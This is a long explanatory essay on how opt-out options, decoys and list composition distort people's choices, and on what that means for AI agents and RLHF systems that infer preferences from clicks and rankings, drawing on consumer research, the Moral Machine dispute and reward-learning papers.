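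Suppose a woman is in the car's path, and the car can save her only by swerving into a man. Some impartial rules would be to stay on course, choose at random, alternate between staying and swerving from one accident to the next, or always swerve right. If the car stays on course, the decision is impartial because the woman's gender plays no part in it. But she never had an equal chance of surviving, and some people would say equal treatment requires that.

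One rule may not be enough to decide. In another of their examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Under a rule of saving the most lives, the car should swerve, but either direction satisfies the rule. Choosing at random among all three courses might kill both people. The car could instead combine the two rules by ruling out staying on course and then choosing at random between left and right.

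Paulo and colleagues tested whether people still want impartiality when the third answer includes a rule for achieving it. They asked 102 people to choose between a child and an elderly person, a man and a woman, and a doctor and a homeless person. Each question also offered one of three impartial answers: leaving the car on course, choosing at random or alternating. People chose the impartial answer 68% of the time overall. They chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to leave the car on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

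The table compares these results with Bigman and Gray's second study and with the sliders.

| Feature | Chose "without considering personal features" | Chose inaction, chance or alternation | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favouring the young |

When asked about age, most people in the 2025 study chose to save the child. The sample was small, and someone may choose an impartial answer for reasons other than impartiality, such as choosing inaction because they object to a car swerving into anybody. Still, large majorities refused to rank people by gender under every wording, while support for ignoring age fell from 77% to 41% as the third answer became more specific. The Moral Machine's claim that people want cars to favour the young therefore has much better support than its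 claims about women or executives.

### Declining to buy

The other common opt-out is "none", and marketing researchers have studied how it affects purchases. In one experiment in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) asked 190 students to imagine shopping for speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. They could buy a product they saw, look for more information or look for other products. When Dhar showed one attractive answering machine, 58% bought it. When he added a second that was about equally attractive, fewer than half bought either. When the second was clearly worse, 77% bought one, presumably the better machine in nearly all cases. Across the four products, adding a good second option lowered purchases by 11 percentage points, and adding a bad one raised them by 14.

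Adding a good second product reduced sales, so people sometimes decline even when something on the list is good enough. The students might have taken two good products on sale as a sign that the shops were full of bargains, which would be a sensible reason to keep looking. So Dhar repeated the experiment with 300 students who had all seen the same five products beforehand, and got similar results.

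His explanation is that people put off choosing when no option is clearly ahead. In a further study, 30 students thought aloud while they decided. Faced with two similarly attractive products, those who declined had an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other. Those who bought had 2.6 about the product they chose and 1.4 about the other. The students weren't spending real money and declining had no downside, so the percentages may not match what happens in shops. Even so, an agent that offers two good plans and a "neither" button should not assume that a user who clicks "neither" dislikes both.

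In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Dhar and Itamar Simonson (2003) found that letting people decline reduced the share of middle options, and of options that were average in every respect, more than the share of others. They attribute this to unsure people falling back on such options when they have to choose. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, similarly propose that people who don't feel they have a preference tend to hedge, defer or pick something middle-of-the-road. If the agent offers Delete, Archive and Leave with no way to decline, some of the people who click Archive, the middle option, are probably undecided, but the agent will count them as supporters of archiving.

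In *Coping with Ambivalence*, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) found over six studies that people who had no neutral answer leaned towards whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and became more averse to risk. So people who would have chosen the neutral answer do not divide evenly between the other options when a researcher removes it. The same may happen when people compare a language model's responses on a scale with no midpoint, like the one Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Someone who finds a dry, accurate response and a friendly, vaguer one equally good overall may pick the accurate one because accuracy matters more to her, and the training data will record it as the better response.

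Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that the mere presence of a no-choice option affects how people decide. If so, a developer who removes a "none" button that nobody uses may still change what people choose.

### Whether forced answers are less reliable

People who have to choose may also contradict themselves more. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested this with headphones that participants had a chance of winning. Everyone saw 26 menus, each with two to five of the same five headsets. One group had to pick one from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 or 50p if that menu later counted and they won.

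The researchers called a person consistent if none of their choices conflicted. Someone's choices conflicted if, for example, they took headset A when B was available and later took B when A was available. Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% were consistent, compared with 71% of the 154 who could put off choosing. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined their two experiments.

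Part of the gap arises because people who skip menus make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. In a December 2020 working-paper version, Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would look consistent on the same menus. The corrected figures are 57% and about 63%, which reduces the gap from 14 points to about 6.

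The effect also seems to depend on the person. Participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the most indecisive third, 46% were consistent when they had to choose and 76% when they could wait. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 69% and 71%. Being able to wait thus made little difference to decisive people, but for indecisive people it seems to have removed choices that reflected little real preference.

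### Three reasons for the same click

Suppose an agent needs to free up space on a shared drive and asks a manager whose old files to delete, Ana's or Ben's. She clicks "No preference". She may be indifferent, in which case the agent can delete either set. She may refuse to rank her two colleagues, in which case it should ignore whose files they are and use some other rule, such as deleting the oldest first. Or she may be avoiding the question, because she hasn't made up her mind or dislikes having to choose, and then the agent should delete nothing yet. (A "don't know" answer may also mean that she has no view at all, which is a separate problem.)

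The evidence in the Moral Machine dispute points to refusal rather than indifference, at least for gender. If the 97.9% who chose equal treatment had been indifferent, people with only two answers should have split about evenly between saving men and saving women, but nearly nine in ten saved women. Most people apparently have a leaning that they act on when they must choose but don't want a car to share. Indifferent people would also have had no reason to prefer the car that ignored personal features, yet about 90% did. Paulo and colleagues also cite De Freitas and Cikara, who found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular social group, even when it was not the group they favoured.

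Avoidance is harder to rule out. *Choosing to avoid*, a study of emotionally difficult purchases, proposes that options such as keeping the status quo appeal to people because they spare them a painful trade-off, such as giving up some safety in a car to get something else. "Treat equally" could offer the same relief to someone who doesn't want to think about dead children. If that were the main reason people chose it, its popularity should fall once the answer spells out that somebody will die. It hardly fell for gender but fell a great deal for age, so some of the original 77% may have been avoiding the question. Dhar's shoppers, by contrast, seem to have been more undecided than distressed, since they declined about as often when two products differed on four features as when they differed on two.

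Researchers can also ask people why they didn't choose. In the first headphone experiment, people who answered "I'm not choosing now" to a menu of two were asked whether the headsets were equally good, whether they couldn't decide, or whether they had some other reason. Anyone who called the headsets equally good had to accept a random pick if that menu counted, which discouraged people from claiming to be indifferent when they weren't. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe another test, from work by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, that adds a small bonus to each option for people who commit to it at once. An indifferent person should take the bonus, while someone who is undecided may give it up to keep both options open.

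Neither test identifies a refusal to rank. The manager might accept a small advantage as a tiebreaker, such as freeing more disk space, and still object to the agent choosing based on whose files they are. An agent could separate all three cases by asking her, "Should I delete either set, choose without considering whose files they are, or leave both for now?" This follow-up also lists options and can suggest answers, but each option leads to a different action.

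The agent could avoid a second interruption by offering those three answers as separate opt-outs in the original question. Christiano and colleagues set a partial precedent by giving their contractors separate answers for ties and for clips they couldn't compare. If the researchers had treated both answers as ties, they would have taught the reward model that two clips were equally good when the contractor had said only that she couldn't compare them.

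## How options change each other's appeal, and what a learning system infers from a choice

Adding an option to a list can change how people choose between the options already on it. The softmax choice rule assumes this never happens, so a system that uses the rule to infer preferences can draw wrong conclusions from sensible choices. It can also go wrong when its record of the available options is inaccurate.

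### What the softmax choice rule assumes

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of choosing between the first two. Formally, for any options $a$ and $b$, and any two option sets $C$ and $D$ that contain both of them,

$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = \frac{P(a \mid D)}{P(b \mid D)}$$

The softmax choice rule implies IIA. Under the rule, the probabilities of two options on the same list have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides them:

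$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{e^{\beta r(b)}} = e^{\beta (r(a) - r(b))}$$

For a given $\beta$, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing $a$ and $b$ depends only on the values of those two options. If Leave is worth 2 to a principal, Archive is worth 1 and $\beta$ is 1, she is 2.72 times as likely to click Leave as Archive, whether the list has two options or twenty.

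The problem is clearest with near-duplicates. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a chatbot that guesses people's favourite pets. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices, and the rule assigns them equal values. If "feline" is added, cat lovers like it exactly as much as "cat", so all three options have the same value and the rule predicts a third of the choices for each. That would mean one in three dog lovers stops choosing "dog" because the list now includes a synonym for "cat". Dog lovers would presumably keep choosing "dog", while cat lovers split between the other two, giving a half, a quarter and a quarter. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after a version with buses that differ only in colour, and trace it to a 1960 book review by Gerard Debreu.

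An agent can easily write such a list, for example by offering Delete, Archive and "Move to the archive folder". If half of its users want to delete and half want to archive, Delete will get twice as many clicks as either of the others. A system that fits the softmax rule to those clicks will assign Delete a value 0.69 higher than archiving, although the users are evenly divided.

The odds in these examples change even though no one's preferences do, because people differ from each other and some options are closer substitutes than others. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using a made-up soft drinks market. Offered Coke or 7-Up, people split evenly. When Pepsi joins the list, nearly everyone who wants a cola takes Pepsi, and the shares become 49% Pepsi, 1% Coke and 50% 7-Up. The odds of Coke against 7-Up fall from even to 1 to 50, though nobody has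 changed their mind about either drink. So an IIA violation in choices pooled across many people doesn't by itself show that any one person's preferences depend on the list.

### Decoys and middle options

The attraction effect is harder to explain if people's tastes are fixed. In this effect, people choose an option more often when the list also includes a clearly worse version of it, known as a decoy. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with invented figures for two sightseeing trips that both come with free coffee. At first, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. Adding a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%.

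If everyone picked whatever was worth most to them, and those values didn't depend on the list, adding an option could never make an existing one more popular. Here at least 10% of people must have switched from Paris to London because of a trip that nobody has a reason to take. De Peuter and colleagues note that researchers have found such reversals within individuals as well as in group averages, so differences between people can't explain all of them.

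Some researchers take these reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues think people do have stable preferences but can only estimate what each option is worth to them. Because these estimates contain errors, people also compare the options feature by feature. London with coffee is clearly better than London without coffee, which gives people a small but reliable piece of evidence for choosing it, and they have no similar evidence for Paris. If they are right, a system that modelled this process could correct for the decoy and recover what the person values.

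The compromise effect is people's tendency to choose options in the middle. Suppose an agent asks how long to keep old contracts, and offers one year or five. Some people choose one year because five seems excessive. If the agent adds "twenty years", five becomes the moderate answer, and some of those people will pick it. The agent's developer may have added the third option only to be thorough. Lists that run from cautious to drastic are especially prone to this effect, because they nearly always have a middle.

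### A voting condition with the same name

Papers on RLHF also use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for a condition in voting theory on how to combine many people's preferences. It requires that the group's choice between two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Standard RLHF assumes IIA for choices, but its results violate IIA for groups.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show this with five people and three colours. Two people like red best, then green, then blue. The other three like blue best, then red, then green. If red and blue are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two. With green included, standard RLHF favours red, because when every pair is compared equally often, it ranks options by their average win rate against all the others. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, 2 against blue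 and 5 against green. Blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red overtakes blue, although nobody has changed their view of the two, because all five people prefer red to green and only three prefer blue to green.

Everyone in this example ranks green immediately below red, so green could be a slightly worse copy of red. Such near-copies are common in training data because language models write most of the responses that people compare. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the values that standard RLHF learns, even when every question shows only two responses. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the dataset. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human raters, duplicates changed the standard method's output much more than the weighted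 method's. However, the weighted method needs a measure of how similar two responses are, and answers that differ by only one word may still differ in an important way.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the averaging with a voting method called a maximal lottery. It always selects an option that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random with carefully set odds. In the example, it would choose blue whether or not green is an option. This helps combine people's preferences, but it doesn't help when a decoy has changed what an individual says.

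### How training can favour the less popular answer

Xu and colleagues argue that IIA can make RLHF reward the opposite of what most people want. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another kind, and everyone is indifferent between answers of the same kind. Each question shows two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices and the minority's answer gets 40%. A reward model that uses the softmax rule can match these figures only by scoring the minority's answer $\ln(4/3)$, or about 0.29, above the other two. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that most people like less. If each question had shown one answer of each kind, the split would have been 60 to 40 and the popular answer would have scored higher.

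They also work out how large a majority has to be to avoid this. Suppose a fraction $\zeta$ of the language model's answers are of the popular kind, and each question shows $n$ answers drawn at random. Training goes wrong if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

This is the share of choices the popular kind would win if people picked at random from lists that contain both kinds. Under the softmax rule, any smaller share counts as evidence of dislike. With two answers per question, the threshold is 50%, so a majority is enough. With four answers per question and a model that writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 66%, so a kind that 60% of people prefer counts as disliked. When there are more than two answers, the threshold rises with $\zeta$, the share of the model's answers that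 are of the popular kind. A language model that already writes mostly what people want is therefore at greater risk of unlearning it.

To test whether this happens with realistic models, Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from two language models. GPT-3.5 mostly gave short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human raters, who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many there were. A reward model trained on 800 pairs of answers identified the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 lists with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, did so in less than half.

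The formula's logic explains the second result. GPT-4 wrote three of the four answers on each list, so picking at random would have selected one of its answers 75% of the time. Its answers were chosen 70% of the time, or about 23% for each answer, compared with 30% for the single answer from GPT-3.5.

The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs. Xu and colleagues simulated the raters, chose the lopsided lists to provoke the failure, and report detailed results for only one prompt. Most RLHF also avoids this particular problem because it compares responses in pairs. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, split their rankings into pairs before training, which preserves the majority's preference in each pair.

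An agent that offers three or four options and learns from the clicks has no such protection. Xu and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a language model suggests several messages to a customer service worker and the developer uses the worker's choice of which to send as training data. If the model offers three versions of a polite refusal and one refund, the refund can look like the best reply even when workers prefer to refuse.

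Some newer training methods can misrepresent what people prefer even when they learn from choices between only two options. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to reproduce the mix of tastes in a population, and it uses the probability that a language model gives to an exact wording as a measure of that wording's value. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer an idea with 100. To match people's choices between pairs, the model must make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then has a total weight of 15 against 100 for the other, so the model expresses it only 13% of the time. Long answers have far more wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to produce needlessly long text.

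### Methods that drop the assumption

Offering options in pairs avoids the problem with the softmax rule, but the results don't show which options are substitutes. "Dog" against "cat", "dog" against "feline" and "cat" against "feline" all split 50–50, as they would for three unrelated pets that people liked equally. Only a three-way choice distinguishes the two cases, because "dog" gets half the choices against "cat" and "feline" but a third against two unrelated pets.

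Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version of this point. Their model lets people's values for different options rise and fall together, so that someone who likes one sequel probably likes the other. They show that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, however many a developer collects, but that asking people to pick the best of three options can. A developer who wants to drop the IIA assumption therefore needs lists of more than two options, even though such lists are risky for a system that still assumes IIA.

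The practical gain has been small so far. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted which of two items a person would prefer, given how that person had ranked four others. On one set of sushi rankings, their model was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the softmax model. On films and jokes there was little or no difference, apparently because some items are popular with everyone.

Correlations mattered more when the task was to put together a short menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the softmax model chose two kinds of tuna, which mostly appeal to the same people. The correlated model paired tuna with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate, and more people in the test group found their favourite on its menu. An agent that writes options faces the same problem, because two good plans that suit the same users cover fewer people than one good plan and another that suits everybody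 else.

Other methods model the effect of the list directly. Zhang and colleagues write the value of option $j$ on list $S$ as a sum:

$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(k,l) + \dots$$

The first term is the value of option $j$ by itself. The second adds the influence of each other option $k$, the third adds the influence of each pair of other options, and so on. The softmax rule then applies to these totals instead of fixed values. The term $v_j(k)$ is positive when $k$ is a decoy that resembles $j$ and negative when $k$ is a close substitute for $j$. In the compromise effect, $v_j(k,l)$ is positive when $j$ lies between the extremes $k$ and $l$.

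On data about how people in the San Francisco area travelled to the shops, the ordinary softmax model gave a typical probability of 18% to the option people chose, and the model with context terms gave 22%. Terms for groups larger than pairs added almost nothing. But the data pool many people's choices, so the improvement may come largely from differences between travellers, as in the drinks market, rather than from the available options affecting what any one traveller preferred.

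De Peuter and colleagues instead built their account of noisy comparisons into the learning system. They tested it on data from people who compared voting districts two at a time and said which was more compact. Their model's total error in predicting these choices was only about 2% lower than the usual softmax model's, but the values it recovered were much better. The researchers checked these values against separate rankings of districts, using a score that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The softmax model scored 0.16 and theirs scored 0.62.

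Judging a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices is therefore risky, since two models can predict almost equally well and disagree badly about what people value. However, the check used only six sets of rankings, in which people judged how compact shapes were rather than what they wanted. On another dataset, about alternative-fuel cars, a simpler context model predicted choices best. All of these models also assume that a fixed value underlies the effects of the list, which may be too strong an assumption if raters' judgements are as unstable as *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests.

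Other methods learn from whole rankings without splitting them into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) compares two such methods. One keeps the softmax rule and therefore IIA. The other uses only the order of the options. The chance that someone picks an option is proportional to $\phi^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of better options on the list and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\phi$ at 0.5, the better of two options gets 67% of the choices and the worse 33%, odds of two to one. If a new option falls between them in quality, the shares become 57%, 29% and 14%, from best to worst, and the odds between the original two double to four to one.

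So the order-based rule violates IIA but still handles duplicates wrongly. If "dog" ranks first and "cat" second, adding "feline" just below "cat" cuts the share of "dog" from 67% to 57%.

Tang and Feng trained a small open language model, Llama-3-8B, with each method and had another model compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama won 40% of the comparisons after standard training on pairs. It won 48% after training on the best of five responses with the softmax rule, 51% with the order-based rule, and 53% when the order-based rule also used the second-best response. Using the top three or four responses didn't improve the result further on this test.

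The gains from longer lists may come partly from the models learning to write more, since all four scores were between 39% and 42% when the test corrected for answer length. A second benchmark, which did not make that correction, also showed a gain, from 33% to 37%. The feedback came from a reward model that scores each response by itself, so the rankings could not contain decoy or compromise effects. The experiment tested how much information rankings carry, but not how well either method copes with the effects of a list on people.

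### An AI model that chooses from lists

AI models that pick from a list can also violate IIA. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (October 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev had to identify what a customer wanted, such as help with a particular banking problem, or label the topic of a news story.

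For each text, the researchers took the right answer and its strongest wrong rival, added a third option, and measured whether the odds between the first two moved. Every kind of addition moved them by more than the model's normal variation from run to run. The typical shift in log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.52. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. Even an option from an unrelated field, which never got more than about 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds. The typical shift grew to about 1 when the researchers added unrelated options until the list had 255, enough to turn 70% into about 46% or 86%.

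Rajput and colleagues also ran the near-duplicate test by adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Under the softmax rule, the right answer's probability should have fallen from 66% to 49%. It fell only to 64%, about what one would expect if the paraphrase drew probability only from the answer it copied. But the paraphrase received just a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability, whereas equal treatment of equivalent wordings would have given it half.

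A comparison model that scored each option separately satisfied IIA almost perfectly, so the paraphrase took probability from the right answer. Jev's sensitivity to the list of options is therefore partly a strength, since a sensible chooser should account for duplicates. The effect of irrelevant padding is harder to defend. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the shifts, but Jev then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

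Adding one option seldom changed Jev's top choice: it did so for 5 or 6% of the banking texts, or 15% when the added option was a paraphrase. The confidence figures are more of a problem for a developer who sets a threshold, such as letting an agent act without asking when a model is 90% sure what the user wants. A threshold tuned on lists of three options may not suit lists of ten. The study covers one version of one model on questions with right answers. Rajput and colleagues leave tests on preferences, and a comparison with people on the same lists, for later work.

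### When the system is wrong about the options

A learning system that doesn't know which options a person was choosing from can misread the choice, even when the person follows the softmax rule exactly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheaper, larger one in dull wrapping. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes she considered both, and infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

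The same thing can happen with a permission prompt. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about what its principal wants done with some files and initially assigns them equal probability.

| Hypothesis | Keep | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers keeping | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| She prefers archiving | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The prompt shows only Archive and Delete, and she clicks Archive. With $\beta$ at 1, the chance of that click is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, if she prefers keeping, and $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, if she prefers archiving. Because the hypotheses started out even, the probability that she prefers archiving becomes

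$$\frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.73} \approx 0.55$$

The click is weak evidence, as it should be, since both kinds of person would rather archive the files than delete them.

Now suppose the agent's log wrongly records that the prompt also offered Keep. The agent then calculates the chance of her clicking Archive as $e/(e^2+e+1)$, or 24%, if she prefers keeping, and $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 67%, if she prefers archiving. Its estimate of the probability that she prefers archiving rises to about 73%, because it infers that she turned down Keep, which she never saw.

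More data makes this error worse. After five such clicks, an agent with the correct record would be 72% confident that she prefers archiving, while an agent with the wrong record would be over 99% confident. Clicks on Delete don't correct the error. With the correct record, a click on Delete lowers the probability that she prefers archiving from 50% to 31%, because someone who prefers keeping loses less by giving up Archive. With the wrong record, the probability of a click on Delete is 9% under both hypotheses, so it leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and no click can make the agent less confident that she prefers archiving.

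The harm from such an error depends on whether the system assumes too few options, too many or a mixture, and on whether the person really had the best option available. Freedman and colleagues tested the possible combinations in four simulated grids, where a robot had to reach a goal and some squares contained lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best of one set of routes, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

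| What the system assumes | Mean regret if the person had the best option | Mean regret if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | 0.04 | cannot occur |
| Too many options | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some real options missing and some false ones added | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. When the best option was available to the person, the errors were small and roughly cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same thing from a short list as from a long one, any harm from mistaking one list for the other equals the benefit of the reverse mistake.

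The agent that wrongly recorded Keep assumed she had more options than she did. This mistake helps if she prefers archiving, because the agent reaches the right belief faster than its evidence justifies. If she prefers keeping, the mistake is one of the harmful cases in the table. But in the grids, assuming too many options more often left the robot less confident than it should have been, so the overconfidence in the files example doesn't generalize.

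The mixture of missing and false options produced by far the worst results, with a maximum regret of 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the set the system assumes she had. Suppose the principal's prompt offered "Delete everything" and "Delete the drafts", and she chose the drafts as the lesser evil. If the log lists Keep, Archive and "Delete the drafts", she appears to have picked the most destructive action available, and the agent will infer that she likes deleting things. This complete reversal can't happen when a system assumes extra options but misses none, as long as the person had a real choice, because the set still includes the options she rejected, and at least one of them is worse.

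Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a system unsure which options a person had should assume a larger set. If the person picks something outside the assumed set, the system can immediately detect that its record is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. These results come from simulated people in toy environments, and the sets were mostly random rather than based on realistic oversights.

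An agent that writes its own prompts has an advantage over the robot in the shop because it can store the exact list it displayed. But that list may differ from the one the person considered. She may have read only the first two options on a small screen, or treated closing the window as another option because she thought it would leave her files alone.

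## Whether there was a settled preference to distort

Some of the ways lists change people's answers may not be distortions. The argument is that a question distorts an answer only if the person already had a preference and the answer misreports it, and that many answers have no such preference behind them. If so, neither a list nor an open question can distort those answers.

A fixed list of options can do harm even when the user has no settled preference to distort. If a user has no view about what to do with her old contracts and clicks Archive because it is listed, whoever wrote the list has largely made the decision, but the agent will record archiving as the user's wish.

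The premise about distortion is also weaker than it seems, because someone can have no view on a question and still have firm wants that bear on it. The owner of the forty contracts may never have thought about archiving, but she does want the signed ones available for the spring audit. A list that leads her to click Delete has distorted her answer, even if she had no earlier preference between Delete and Archive. The argument therefore works best for questions that don't affect anything the person cares about.

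### Opinions that people do not have

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964, and *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long argument that followed. Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers two years apart were only weakly correlated, at 0.3 to 0.5. Gradual changes of mind could not easily explain this, because national opinion had hardly changed and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart.

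Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and others answered at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answer should not help to predict their 1960 answer. People who stayed on one side were a mixture of those with real opinions and those who had guessed the same way twice, so their answers should be partly predictable. The model's predictions were almost perfect on a question about power and housing, and close on the others. In the most extreme case, the model implied that up to 80% of people had no real position.

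Other researchers blamed the questions. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, argued that answers can vary around a real attitude, as when someone mildly in favour of a policy gives opposite answers to a vague question in different years. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same survey and also concluded that the error lay mainly in the questions. Smith thinks both camps draw too sharp a line between having an attitude and lacking one. People range from those who have never heard of an issue, through those with weak or confused feelings about it, to those with firm views. It is particularly unclear whether someone who understands the question and forms a sincere opinion on the spot counts as having an attitude.

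The effect of offering "don't know" is more direct evidence that some people answer questions without having a view. Schuman and Presser found that listing it as an option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the question did not mention that answer, compared with 22.4% when it did. Some of the additional people may have had a weak view but were willing to leave it unreported when offered an easier answer.

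People also give opinions on things they don't understand. In a 1950s study that Smith cites, 14% to 47% of people who could not define a term in a question answered the question anyway. Likewise, if an agent asks which of two file formats to save a report in and offers only a button for each, some people who have heard of neither will click one.

### Preferences that people form while answering

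The classic demonstration of constructed preferences is the reversal that Slovic discusses, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. It comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
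|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Risky | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, so it pays $3.95 on average. The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of several such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

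A person who values the safe bet more should choose it and also ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. They were not indifferent between the bets, since they described their preferences as just as strong in these pairs as in pairs where their choices and prices agreed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Someone might halve the $16 prize because winning is unlikely and ask $8, about twice the bet's expected value. The $4 prize is nearly certain, so it needs hardly any adjustment. On average, students priced risky bets $3.56 above their expected value and safe bets 7 cents below it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the chance of winning.

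The bets in this experiment were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another with 14 students who played for real money. Each student saw every bet three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final one. In 32% of the final pairs of answers, students chose the safe bet but priced the risky one higher. The opposite reversal occurred in only 5%. Carelessness can't account for this difference, because the best-fitting version of a carelessness model predicts that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

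Reversals can cost people money. Suppose someone prices the risky bet at $8 and the safe one at $4, but would rather play the safe one. An experimenter can sell her the risky bet for $8, swap it for the safe one, which she prefers, and buy that back for $4. She is now $4 poorer and owns no bet. Of the 11 students interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about a trick like this. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected their real feelings.

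The students had some settled preferences, since all of them presumably wanted more money and better odds. But they seem to have lacked a fixed rate of exchange between the two, and each question led them to a different rate. An agent's principal is probably often in the same situation. She wants a tidy folder and to keep anything she might need, but she may never have decided how much of one to give up for the other.

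### Inconsistent answers in AI feedback

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to the human judgements that developers use to train AI models. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Discard it or give it less weight |
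| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, which may still be forming | Train on it |

One proposed way to tell these apart is to ask the same person the same thing at different times, in different words or with the options in a different order, and to check whether her answers to related questions fit together. Such tests miss some problems. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass the tests, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

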